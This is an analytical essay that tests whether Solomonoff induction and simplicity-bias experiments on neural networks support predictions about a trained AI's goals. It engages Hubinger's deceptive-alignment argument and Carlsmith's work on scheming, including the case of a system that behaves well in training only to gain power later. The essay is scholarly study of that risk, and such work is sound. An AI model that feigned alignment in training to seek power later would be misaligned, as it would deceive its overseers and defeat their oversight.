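# Does Solomonoff induction license simplicity arguments about trained neural networks?

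## The inference from Solomonoff induction to trained networks

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting data, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, discards the programs whose output contradicts the data, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. No computer can carry out the method in full, but theorists use it as a standard for judging methods that computers can carry out. Training a neural network, the kind of system behind current AI, instead means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit the data.

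Some researchers think Solomonoff induction and neural network training are closely related, and a few go on to draw conclusions about the goals of future AI systems. They argue, roughly, that short programs deserve more prior weight than long ones and that networks are biased toward simple functions. They conclude that training yields the algorithmically simplest system that fits the data, and that one can predict a trained system's likely goals by comparing how many bits of program each goal would take.

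Some researchers do argue from Solomonoff induction to trained networks. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) opens with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asking the researcher Dan Selsam why learning from unlabelled data works. Selsam credited compression and said that "the ideal intelligence is called Solomonoff induction". Furman thinks that researchers at the leading labs widely hold some version of this view, though few write it out, and grants that the evidence doesn't establish a consistent bias toward simplicity. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the argument to models' goals. Hubinger described one picture of training in which the outcome depends heavily on the path a run happens to take, and another in which similar runs all end at the simplest model that fits, with simplicity measured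 by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the second picture, and warned that these biases are confusing and that researchers know little about them.

### Program length

A program here is a finite string of bits that a machine reads and acts on. A universal machine, such as a laptop with unlimited memory, can run any program because it can read a description of another machine and then imitate that machine on whatever input follows. Given a fixed universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and stop.

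A program for the 128-bit alternating string 010101... needs only an instruction to repeat, the pattern 01 and the number 64, written in seven binary digits. If the string is a million bits long instead, only the count gets longer, from seven digits to nineteen. A string that records 128 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no such short program, and its shortest program more or less contains the string itself. This is because there are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2^128 strings of 128 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

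No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. To show that a program is the shortest that outputs x, one has to rule out every shorter program, but some of these run forever and no general method can identify which. A good compression of x gives only an upper bound on K(x).

K also depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Let V be another universal machine. Some program of c bits makes V imitate U, so putting those c bits in front of any program for U makes V produce the same output. Hence K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c for every string x, and swapping U and V gives the reverse bound with its own constant. This machine constant doesn't grow with x, so it hardly matters for very long strings.

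For short strings, the choice of machine can matter a great deal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a philosopher's critical survey of the theory, points out that the difference in a given string's complexity between two machines can be arbitrarily large if the machines are chosen after the string. For example, a machine could output our coin-toss string on reading a single 1, and on reading a 0 run the rest of its input exactly as U would. This machine is universal, and on it the coin-toss string has complexity 1, while the alternating string has a higher complexity.

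### Weights from coin flips

A prior is the weight that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, derive this weight from coin flips. If fair coin tosses set each bit on the machine's program tape, the probability that the tape starts with a particular L-bit program is 2^-L, because the first L tosses must all match the program's bits.

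The probability that the machine outputs x is then the sum of these weights over every program p that outputs x:

m(x) = Σ 2^-|p|

where |p| is the length of p. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* gives the same formula. The sum only makes sense if no valid program is the beginning of another, since otherwise the same tape would count twice. Under that restriction the weights 2^-K add up to at most 1. Without it, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes, they add up to infinity.

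Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024 and twenty divide it by about a million. Suppose the data so far are the 128 alternating bits. "Alternate for ever" fits them, and so does "alternate for 128 bits, then print ones". The second program needs extra bits to specify where to switch and what to print afterwards, so it has much less weight, and the reasoner expects the next bit to be 0. A length difference of c bits, where c is the machine constant, changes the probability by a factor of up to 2^c. If the translation between two machines takes 500 bits, that factor is about 10^150.

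We can also explain the coin-flip weights by counting tapes, and this explanation is the one that makes people think of neural networks. Among all tapes of some fixed length N, a program that uses only the first L bits leaves N − L bits free, so 2^(N−L) different tapes all do the same thing. Their share of the total is again 2^-L. Simple behaviours get more weight because more tapes produce them. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a 2024 set of slides by Lucius Bushnaq, applies this idea to networks. Parameter settings take the place of programs, and simple functions fill exponentially more of the space of settings than complicated ones. Bushnaq called the slides oversimplified and not rigorous, but they state the analogy clearly.

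### From weights to functions

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights. Training begins from random weights. Gradient descent calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error on the training examples, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common version, uses a random batch of examples at each step.

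Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, study a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns a single 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a table of 128 rows fully describes the function it computes. With the rows in binary counting order, the column of outputs is a string of 128 bits. Our alternating string is then the function that copies its last input, and our coin-toss string is a function that one can hardly describe except by reading out the whole table. There are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38.

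If the network is trained on 64 of the rows, about 2 × 10^19 functions agree with all 64 and differ on the remaining ones. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the unseen rows, as Mingard and colleagues show, yet trained networks do far better than chance when the target function is simple. Something other than the data must make the network favor some of these functions over others, and whatever does this is the learner's inductive bias. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that score low on some measure of complexity. The measure has to be stated because different measures can rank the same functions differently.

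One place to look for the bias is the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that those weights compute. Many settings lead to the same function. Nudge one weight slightly and usually all 128 outputs stay as they were. Some functions therefore own large regions of the space of weights, while others own slivers or nothing. To put a number on this, draw the weights at random and let P(f) be the probability that the network computes f:

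P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a complete setting of the weights, p(θ) is the distribution the weights are drawn from, and the bracket equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is a prior over functions, defined much like m(x), with random weights in place of the random tape and the network in place of the universal machine. Mingard and colleagues find that it also behaves somewhat like m(x), in that it gives much more probability to functions with compressible tables.

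Still, the network in this experiment isn't a universal machine, because it stops after a fixed number of operations, whatever its weights. Ebtekar and colleagues think that the best current AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they accept that narrow networks differ from short programs. Small networks can encode small circuits, but a machine that can run any program also needs recurrence and an external memory. They leave open whether the bias in the space of weights favours all short programs.

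*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a different objection. It concerns the source of the assumptions that make a network's predictions succeed, not whether the network can represent algorithms. Grau-Moya and colleagues had trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of randomly generated programs. The paper attributes the program-like structure to that data and argues that ordinary training introduces no mixture over programs, however much computation is used. Ebtekar and colleagues have a partial reply. Any training data leave the behaviour on new inputs open, so networks that did well on new inputs must have had some bias of their own, and the data can't be the whole explanation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the bias is toward short programs, which the inference requires.

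### Trusting simple hypotheses and producing simple systems

Whether a reasoner should put more trust in simpler hypotheses is a separate question from whether a particular physical process, such as gradient descent on a particular network, produces simple systems. Solomonoff's theory is about the first question. A rule for how to reason doesn't explain what a physical process produces, just as what a geologist ought to believe doesn't explain why a river drops its large stones before its small ones.

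Someone who accepts the universal prior completely can still expect a trained network to be complex. Suppose an engineer uses that prior to predict the result of a training run. The hypotheses are then theories of the run, and the prior favours short ones, which might contain little more than the training code, the data and the starting weights. If the best such theory implies that gradient descent will settle on a needlessly complicated system, the engineer should expect that system, because the prior does not require a simple process to produce the simplest thing that fits.

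Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), makes much the same distinction between the simplicity of a hypothesis about what SGD will select and the simplicity of the algorithm inside the selected model. Carlsmith also separates several meanings of "simplicity". "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language like Python. "Parameter simplicity" concerns how many weights the network uses to implement the algorithm. "Trivial simplicity" is just another name for higher prior probability. For example, among a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Hubinger's comparison of goals relies on re-writing simplicity, and it would be circular to support that comparison by showing that training favours whatever was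 more probable to begin with.

Hubinger argues for joining the two questions. On what he calls a realist approach to Occam's razor, real-world data follow a simplicity prior, so models with some other bias generalise worse. Developers want models that generalise, so their choices will push toward simplicity. This argument gives a mechanism, which the analogy with Solomonoff induction alone lacks. But calling a bias "a simplicity bias" says little about it, because any probability distribution ν favours short descriptions relative to a code that gives each x a description of about log 1/ν(x) bits. Ebtekar and colleagues concede this point, and Sterkenburg uses it to argue against reading the results of Mingard and colleagues as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. So when a network generalises well, this shows that its bias suits the data, but whether program length is the right measure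 of that bias remains an empirical question.

### Four steps to a claim about goals

An argument from Solomonoff's theory to the goals of a trained system requires four steps, which need quite different kinds of evidence.

1. From the theory to a computable learner. Solomonoff's guarantees, which limit how far its predictions can fall behind those of any computable rival, belong to a method that no computer can run. Some of the case for the method has to survive in learners that computers can run.

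2. From random weights to simple functions. P(f) has to favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues measure complexity with a compression-based score, since K itself is out of reach, and the two might agree on small tables and disagree elsewhere.

3. From random weights to trained weights. Nobody trains a network by drawing weights until some happen to fit. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that such random drawing would give. Dmitry Vaintrob, who discussed the slides with Bushnaq, denies that training samples from this prior: gradient descent can only reach a solution if a path of small improvements leads there, and the most compressed solution may have no such path. Training methods that also keep the weights small could add a bias of their own, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*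 (2026) argues that this one does favour short programs.

4. From simple functions to simple goals. The complexity of a function is a property of its table of inputs and outputs. A goal, if the network has one, belongs to the mechanism that produces the table, and systems with different goals can behave identically on every training example. Hubinger bridges the gap by supposing that the rival systems share the same model of the world and the same planning machinery, so that only the goal adds or saves bits. Carlsmith doubts that the parts separate so cleanly, because a system that behaves well in training only to gain power later has extra reasoning to do, and this reasoning may itself take up weights.

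## Whether the case for Solomonoff induction carries over to a computable learner

The first step of the argument requires some advantage of Solomonoff induction to carry over to computable learners. The obvious candidate is a guarantee about log loss, a standard penalty for probabilistic predictions. If a predictor assigned probability p to the bit that came up, its log loss on that bit is −log₂ p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, a probability of 1 gives no loss, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits. The probability a predictor assigns to a whole string is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive bit, so its total loss is −log₂ of the string's probability. A predictor's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's.

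### The regret bound

Take a list of predictors, where predictor i gives the string x probability μ_i(x), and give each one a positive weight w(i) so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of the list is the predictor

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

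−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is predictor i's. So the mixture's total loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −log w(i) bits, for any string of any length. If the weight is 1/1,024, the regret is at most ten bits, even over a string of a million bits. When the list contains every computable predictor, the mixture therefore does almost as well in the long run as any of them.

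The proof requires every weight w(i) to be positive, but it doesn't require simpler programs to have larger weights. Suppose a ten-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a million-bit program has a minute weight. If we swap the two weights, the theorem still holds, and the million-bit program gets the bound the ten-bit program had. The universal prior's choice of weights, about 2^-K, gives a tight bound on how much worse the predictor can do than a short program, and a loose bound for long programs.

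Under any weighting, including the swapped one, only finitely many programs can have a weight above a given level, so every program beyond some length has a weight below it. A defender of Occam's razor can cite this fact, but it doesn't determine which of two particular programs should have more weight, which we would need to know to compare two possible goals of an AI system.

Sterkenburg also considers filling the program tape with a biased coin. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a long program made mostly of ones can outweigh a short one made mostly of zeros. Yet over all suitable universal machines, this coin yields exactly the same set of priors as the fair coin. The fair coin, which gives the weight 2^-L, is therefore one of many ways to write these priors down. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result and used it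 to justify drawing random programs from a skewed distribution, which gave them 137 times as many interesting programs without losing universality. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff induction predicts well because it gives every rival's predictions positive weight, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation.

### What a computable learner gives up

Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the correct ones on data from any computable source. The mixture of all computable predictors is universally reliable, but an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable predictor is. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing whichever bit it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the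 predictor loses at least one bit at every step. The program predicts the sequence perfectly, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

We could add that program to the predictor's list of candidates, but the enlarged predictor is still computable, so the same construction produces a new sequence that it fails to predict.

The sequence that defeats a language model contains, in effect, a copy of the model, and nobody expects to meet it in practice. So Putnam's argument isn't evidence that real learners predict badly, but it does mean that we can't justify trusting their predictions by appealing to Solomonoff induction.

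Approximating Solomonoff's probabilities step by step on a computer doesn't avoid the problem either, because the computer has to stop at some point and issue a prediction. Nobody can follow a stopping rule that isn't computable, and a computable rule produces a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal way to learn the prior itself, but this faces the same obstacle because, as the paper acknowledges, such learning is as incomputable as the original method.

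Parts of the guarantee carry over to a computable learner. The regret bound holds for any list of predictors, so a computable mixture of a thousand predictors with equal weights does at most ten bits worse than the best of them. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a method that runs all programs in parallel and gives more computing time to shorter ones. It competes with every program that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with that program's length. Neither method is much like gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters and keeps no explicit list of predictors.

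Perhaps a learner could come close to the universal mixture without matching it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what such a near-copy would keep. They consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, is at most η bits worse than the mixture's. For a source of complexity K, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about K. The near-copy's can be as large as about

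K + η · 2^K

and Li and Teng prove that, up to a constant factor, infinitely many sources reach this level. With η at a thousandth of a bit and K at 30, the second term is about a million. The reason is that a predictor can be ignorant along one rare path almost for free. The mixture seldom generates that path, so errors there barely raise the average loss, but a source that always follows the path exposes every one of them.

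The guarantee is much better on average. When each source is weighted as in the mixture, the average extra squared error is at most 0.7η. This helps explain how approximate learners can score well on broad benchmarks. But the average-case theorem holds for any mixture weights and does not depend on program length. For a network trained on text, the relevant weights are each source's share of the text.

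Applied to the universal mixture, these results can only help up to some fixed sequence length. If η stayed finite on endless sequences, the near-copy would have finite total error on every computable source, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can achieve this. So for any real network, η must grow without limit as the sequences get longer.

### Naming the measure and the machine

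Calling a learner "biased toward simplicity" rules out no predictor unless we name the measure of simplicity, because every predictor favours data with short descriptions in its own code. A predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to our sequence of 128 coin tosses has a code that writes the sequence in one bit. Sterkenburg adds that a computable predictor must have a computable code, so its code lengths can't be Kolmogorov complexities.

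Sterkenburg makes a parallel objection to the claim that a learner approximates Solomonoff induction. The usual approximation limits the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, and higher limits are meant to bring it closer to the ideal. But we can design a universal machine around any computable predictor, even a silly one that always gives probability 9/10 to the next bit being 1. The machine runs this predictor when its input starts with 0, and acts like a normal universal machine only when its input starts with a thousand 1s. If the limit excludes such long inputs, only the silly predictor remains in the mixture. It still counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on that machine, and raising the limits would lead to the full method.

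One can avoid this by naming a universal machine in advance and measuring how closely the learner approximates Solomonoff induction on that machine. The claim is then a factual one that could be false. But much of the inductive bias now comes from the choice of machine, and Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to choose one universal machine over another, since its guarantee holds for all of them.

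### Convergence or approximation

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't combine their usual replies to two objections. The first objection is that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that predictions from different machines' priors converge with probability 1, because each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that another gives it. The second objection is that the prior is incomputable, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations.

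Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and different priors can do this for different sequences. In a simple case drawn from one of Neth's examples, the fair-coin prior always gives the next bit probability 1/2, so it gives the endless sequence of zeros probability zero. Another computable prior gives that sequence probability 1. After any run of zeros, however long, the first prior still gives the next zero probability 1/2 and the second gives it probability 1. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. By this theorem, if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two toward maximal disagreement.

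If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns, they would converge, but we would have assumed from the start that those patterns never occur. Solomonoff's method was supposed to need no such assumption. Neth also considers someone who adopts a true Solomonoff prior and uses the approximation only to calculate it, but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior at all. This defence seems even weaker for a neural network, which has no prior separate from its weights that its outputs could approximate.

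The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but it doesn't show that they will disagree. Two networks trained on similar text may well make similar predictions, but that would be because of their shared data and design, not the convergence theorem. Likewise, someone who compares the program lengths of two goals can't dismiss the choice of machine by arguing that enough data will make its effect negligible.

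### The reply from no-free-lunch results

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is incomputable, and offer what I take to be its strongest defence.

They start from no-free-lunch theorems, which generalize the earlier point that the seen rows of a table don't determine the unseen ones. In their example, an unknown function takes the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes every number to itself, including 0. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits the three observations, and it takes 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0.

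A learner's starting bias can't itself come from data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies when we try to learn from experience which functions to expect. Even if we have seen many past functions in full, the next one could be any function, and equally many continuations lead to each. Evolution faces the same problem. If creatures each compute one fixed function and die at their first mistake, and the starting population contains all functions equally, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

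The bias they recommend favours predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can reach them from the information we already have. They model this information as a second tape, q, which the universal machine can consult, and which might hold a snapshot of the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the command that downloads it is short, so *Hamlet* is simple relative to such a q. Let M^q be the Solomonoff predictor for a machine with access to q, and let μ_p be a rival predictor with code p. Their theorem is that for every string x,

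L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + constant

Here L is total log loss, so the left side is the regret of M^q against the rival. MI^q(p : x) is the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background information q, measured as the number of bits by which the Solomonoff predictor's loss on x would fall if it were given the rival's code as well as q. MI^p(q : x) is the information about the data that is in q but not in the rival's code, and it lowers the bound. The constant depends only on the universal machine. The theorem holds however x was generated.

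If x records a thousand coin tosses and the rival's code contains a copy of them, the rival loses nothing, M^q loses about a thousand bits, and MI^q(p : x) is also about a thousand. If the code instead contains a thousand unrelated random bits, they don't help to predict x, so the bound stays small. An older bound, based on the length of the rival's code, would have allowed a regret of about a thousand bits. A companion theorem shows that a short program, even with access to random bits, can't be expected to produce code that holds much information about x beyond what q already holds. So nobody can devise a much better predictor than M^q without using new information.

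This is a good answer to why one should trust Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that M^q may predict badly, but if it does, no predictor within our reach does much better. The proof again relies on p having positive weight, since a random program with access to p has some chance of running it. The result covers only log loss. If we count mistakes in yes-or-no predictions instead, there is a string on which the method gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half right.

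The theorem implies very little about what a given training run produces. M^q is incomputable, so a trained network can enter the inequality only as the rival, μ_p, and the inequality then limits how far the network can outperform M^q. A network that predicts very badly easily satisfies this limit, and so does one that predicts well with a needlessly complicated algorithm. A network trained on the three observations above could learn the cubic function without contradicting the theorem.

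The no-free-lunch results don't fill this gap either. They show that data alone can't justify a bias to someone who starts with no assumptions. Researchers studying a particular network's bias do start with assumptions, and can measure that bias as they would anything else.

The theorem is also difficult to use in support of claims about goals, because "short" here means short relative to q. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could contain common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the learned weights for a pretrained one. A goal that takes a long program to specify from scratch might need only a brief pointer once q contains a description of it. Hubinger's argument uses a different quantity, the length of the goal when rewritten in Python.

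### Claims that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Some researchers claim that a trained model approximates Solomonoff induction when it reads the start of a sequence and predicts the rest, with its weights fixed. Others claim that gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction when it selects the weights. Only the claim about gradient descent would support conclusions about which system training produces, but most of the evidence concerns the claim about trained models.

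Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained five kinds of network to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. The networks included transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). A network that learned the distribution of these outputs perfectly would predict like a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on time and program length. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that training converges on this predictor if the network can represent it and the training algorithm can find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and note that they make the conclusion a tautology.

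Larger networks predicted better in the experiment. Nobody can compute the loss of Solomonoff induction, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on it, calculated from the programs that had generated the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction. A second test used a simpler family of sources for which the best possible predictor is computable, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM roughly matched that predictor. The transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

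Sterkenburg's charge of emptiness doesn't apply to this experiment, because the machine was chosen in advance and generated the data, but the trained networks still lack universal reliability, as any network does. The bigger problem for the argument about goals is that the preference for short programs came from the training data, as noted earlier. The convergence proof also assumes unlimited data, and Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that this makes a network's own inductive bias less relevant. The experiment shows that networks can learn to predict somewhat like Solomonoff induction when doing so predicts the training data well. It doesn't show which solutions gradient descent tends to find when several fit the data equally well.

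In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) distinguish claims about transformers from a claim about SGD. They set out four hypotheses: that transformers can be modelled as approximations of Solomonoff induction, that they approximate it more closely than other sequence predictors do, that they do so specifically at test time, and that SGD approximates it during training, better than other training schemes do. For the SGD hypothesis, they suggest treating the whole training corpus as the string that Solomonoff induction would read.

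Sterkenburg's objection applies to the mere claim that transformers can be modelled as approximations to Solomonoff induction, because any computable method can be modelled this way for some choice of machine. It also applies to Wan and Mei's 2025 paper, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, if they claim no more than its title. Ebtekar and colleagues cite that paper for the view that language models' learning within a text resembles Solomonoff induction. That view is also about a trained model's predictions, not how training determined its weights.

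Young and Witbrock's comparative hypotheses are easier to test, since "more closely than other methods" could turn out false once someone fixes a machine and a measure of closeness. The argument from Solomonoff induction to trained systems depends on the hypothesis about SGD. To test it, researchers would have to choose a computable stand-in for the Solomonoff predictor on a specified machine, then check whether SGD comes closer to it than other ways of finding weights that fit the same data.

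## Simplicity bias in networks with random parameters

The second step of the argument concerns P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. If a network's bias resembles Solomonoff's prior, only functions with short programs should have a high P(f). Researchers can check this on small networks by drawing the weights millions of times and counting how often each function appears. A theoretical upper limit on how probable a complex function can be also gives them a reason to expect it.

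### Where the bound comes from

On a universal machine, the connection between probability and program length is a theorem. The shortest program for a string x contributes 2^-K(x) to its probability m(x), so m(x) can't be lower than that. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that it can't be much higher either:

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here c depends on the machine but not on x. This result is the coding theorem.

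*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for ordinary computable maps, meaning any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a neural network, the input is a setting of the weights, and the output is the table of the function the network computes with those weights.

The derivation uses the fact that common outputs can have short names. Given a program for the map, we could run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for commoner outputs. A standard coding method gives an output with probability P(x) a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output that comes from one input in 1,024 gets eleven bits. The map and the codeword together determine x. So the shortest description of x, given the map, is at most about −log₂ P(x) bits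 long, and rearranging this gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + constant)

where K(x | map) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the map's own program is already available.

If the map's program is short, knowing the map saves few bits in describing x, so K(x | map) is close to K(x). Every distribution favours outputs with short descriptions in its own code, and in general that code might be very peculiar. But a simple map's code takes few bits to write down in any standard language, so outputs with short codewords must also have low Kolmogorov complexity.

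Since nobody can compute K, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a computable score K̃:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues write −b, which only changes the sign of the constant. They treat this final form as a working assumption and test it on examples. They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity score of any output. This value of a mostly corrects for the scale of the score, and it makes the bound fall to about one over the number of outputs when complexity is greatest.

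The map must be simple compared with its outputs, be nonlinear, and have many possible outputs but far more inputs. It also shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compressor. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in several systems that meet these conditions, including a model of a biological clock with 15 adjustable parameters and the folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long, where fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all sequences. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and deep neural networks to the examples. However, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, nobody has yet determined in general which systems show the bias.

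One map that fails the conditions resembles a layer of a neural network. Dingle and colleagues multiplied a 32-by-32 matrix of random 1s and −1s by a string of 32 bits, then replaced each entry of the product with 1 if it was zero or more and with 0 otherwise. Across a billion sampled inputs, a small fraction of the outputs accounted for most of the samples, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix has 1,024 random entries and the output only 32 bits, so the map is complex compared with its outputs. When they instead built the matrix from shifted copies of a single row, the map showed simplicity bias if that row was simple.

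In that example the weights are fixed and the input varies, whereas in the parameter-function map the architecture is fixed and the weights vary. An architecture takes only a few lines of code to describe, so the map is plausibly simple enough for the bound to apply.

The bound still doesn't show that networks have any bias. If all 2^128 tables of 128 bits were equally likely, each would have probability 2^-128. No table has a complexity much above 128, so this uniform distribution would also satisfy the bound. The theory implies that if a simple map strongly favours some outputs, those outputs must be simple. Experiments are needed to show whether networks do strongly favour some functions.

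### First measurements

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, like the one described earlier. Between the inputs and the output, the network had two layers of 40 ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero.

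They scored each table with Dingle and colleagues' version of Lempel-Ziv complexity. The method cuts the string into words from left to right, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂ of the string's length (log₂ 128 = 7). The alternating string splits into 0, 1 and the remainder, which only repeats what came before, so it has three words and a score of 21. A constant table gets a score of 7 by a special rule, and a coin-toss string scores about 128 or slightly more.

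All the functions that came up often had low complexity scores. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the formula 1/(89r), which has no adjustable parameters, fitted the probability of the function at rank r well. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be 3 × 10^-39. Over all 2^128 functions, the formula implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample was 10^10 draws, so the researchers could observe at most about ten of those orders, and the other 29 are extrapolation.

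The choice of weight distribution made little difference. A function's probability also fell as its complexity rose by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for it. These measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they could detect.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, a four-layer image-recognition network applied to 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For each random draw of weights, they recorded how the network labelled the photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time measured by a score that estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. The theory is a little weaker here because the map now includes the photographs, which take far more bits to describe than their labels do. The derivation therefore limits only the complexity of the labels given the photographs.

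A 2019 theorem, which Mingard and colleagues summarise in the 2023 version of their study, explains part of the bias. It concerns the perceptron, a single-layer network that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is positive. With random weights, every possible number of ones in the perceptron's table is equally likely. For example, a seven-input perceptron computes the all-zeros table exactly when all seven weights are negative, which has a probability of 1/128. If all tables were equally likely, the probability would be 2^-128. In very wide ReLU networks, the bias towards tables of mostly zeros or mostly ones grows with the number of layers.

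A tendency to give the same answer to every input can't fully explain the apparent simplicity bias. Such a tendency would favor tables of mostly zeros or mostly ones, which compress well. But even among tables with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the alternating table came up much more often than the average table.

### Simple functions that random networks rarely compute

The bound limits probability only from above, so a function can have a short program and still be rare. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five inputs, where a function's output table has 32 bits. The table that repeats 1001 eight times outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. This function never came up in 10^8 random draws, though it takes one short line of Python and scores 20 by the Lempel-Ziv formula. The same is true of the length and score of the function whose table repeats 0011, which copies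 the fourth input and which they use as a typical simple target.

This result shows that the function's low complexity gave it no large advantage. It doesn't show that the network produces the function less often than chance, because if all the tables were equally likely, any particular one would come up only about once in four billion draws.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives a reason why outputs with probabilities far below the bound can't take up much of the total probability. These outputs come from inputs that are simpler than average, and most inputs are complex, so few inputs produce them. A random draw will therefore usually land on a function whose probability is near the bound. But many of the possible outputs have probabilities well below it, so an output picked from the list of possibilities may well be one of them.

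This is a problem for arguments about goals, in which someone names two candidates in advance and compares their lengths. Dingle and colleagues do suggest using complexity to predict which of two outputs is more probable. This should work well when both outputs have probabilities near the bound, but the prediction could be badly wrong for a function like "the last two inputs are equal".

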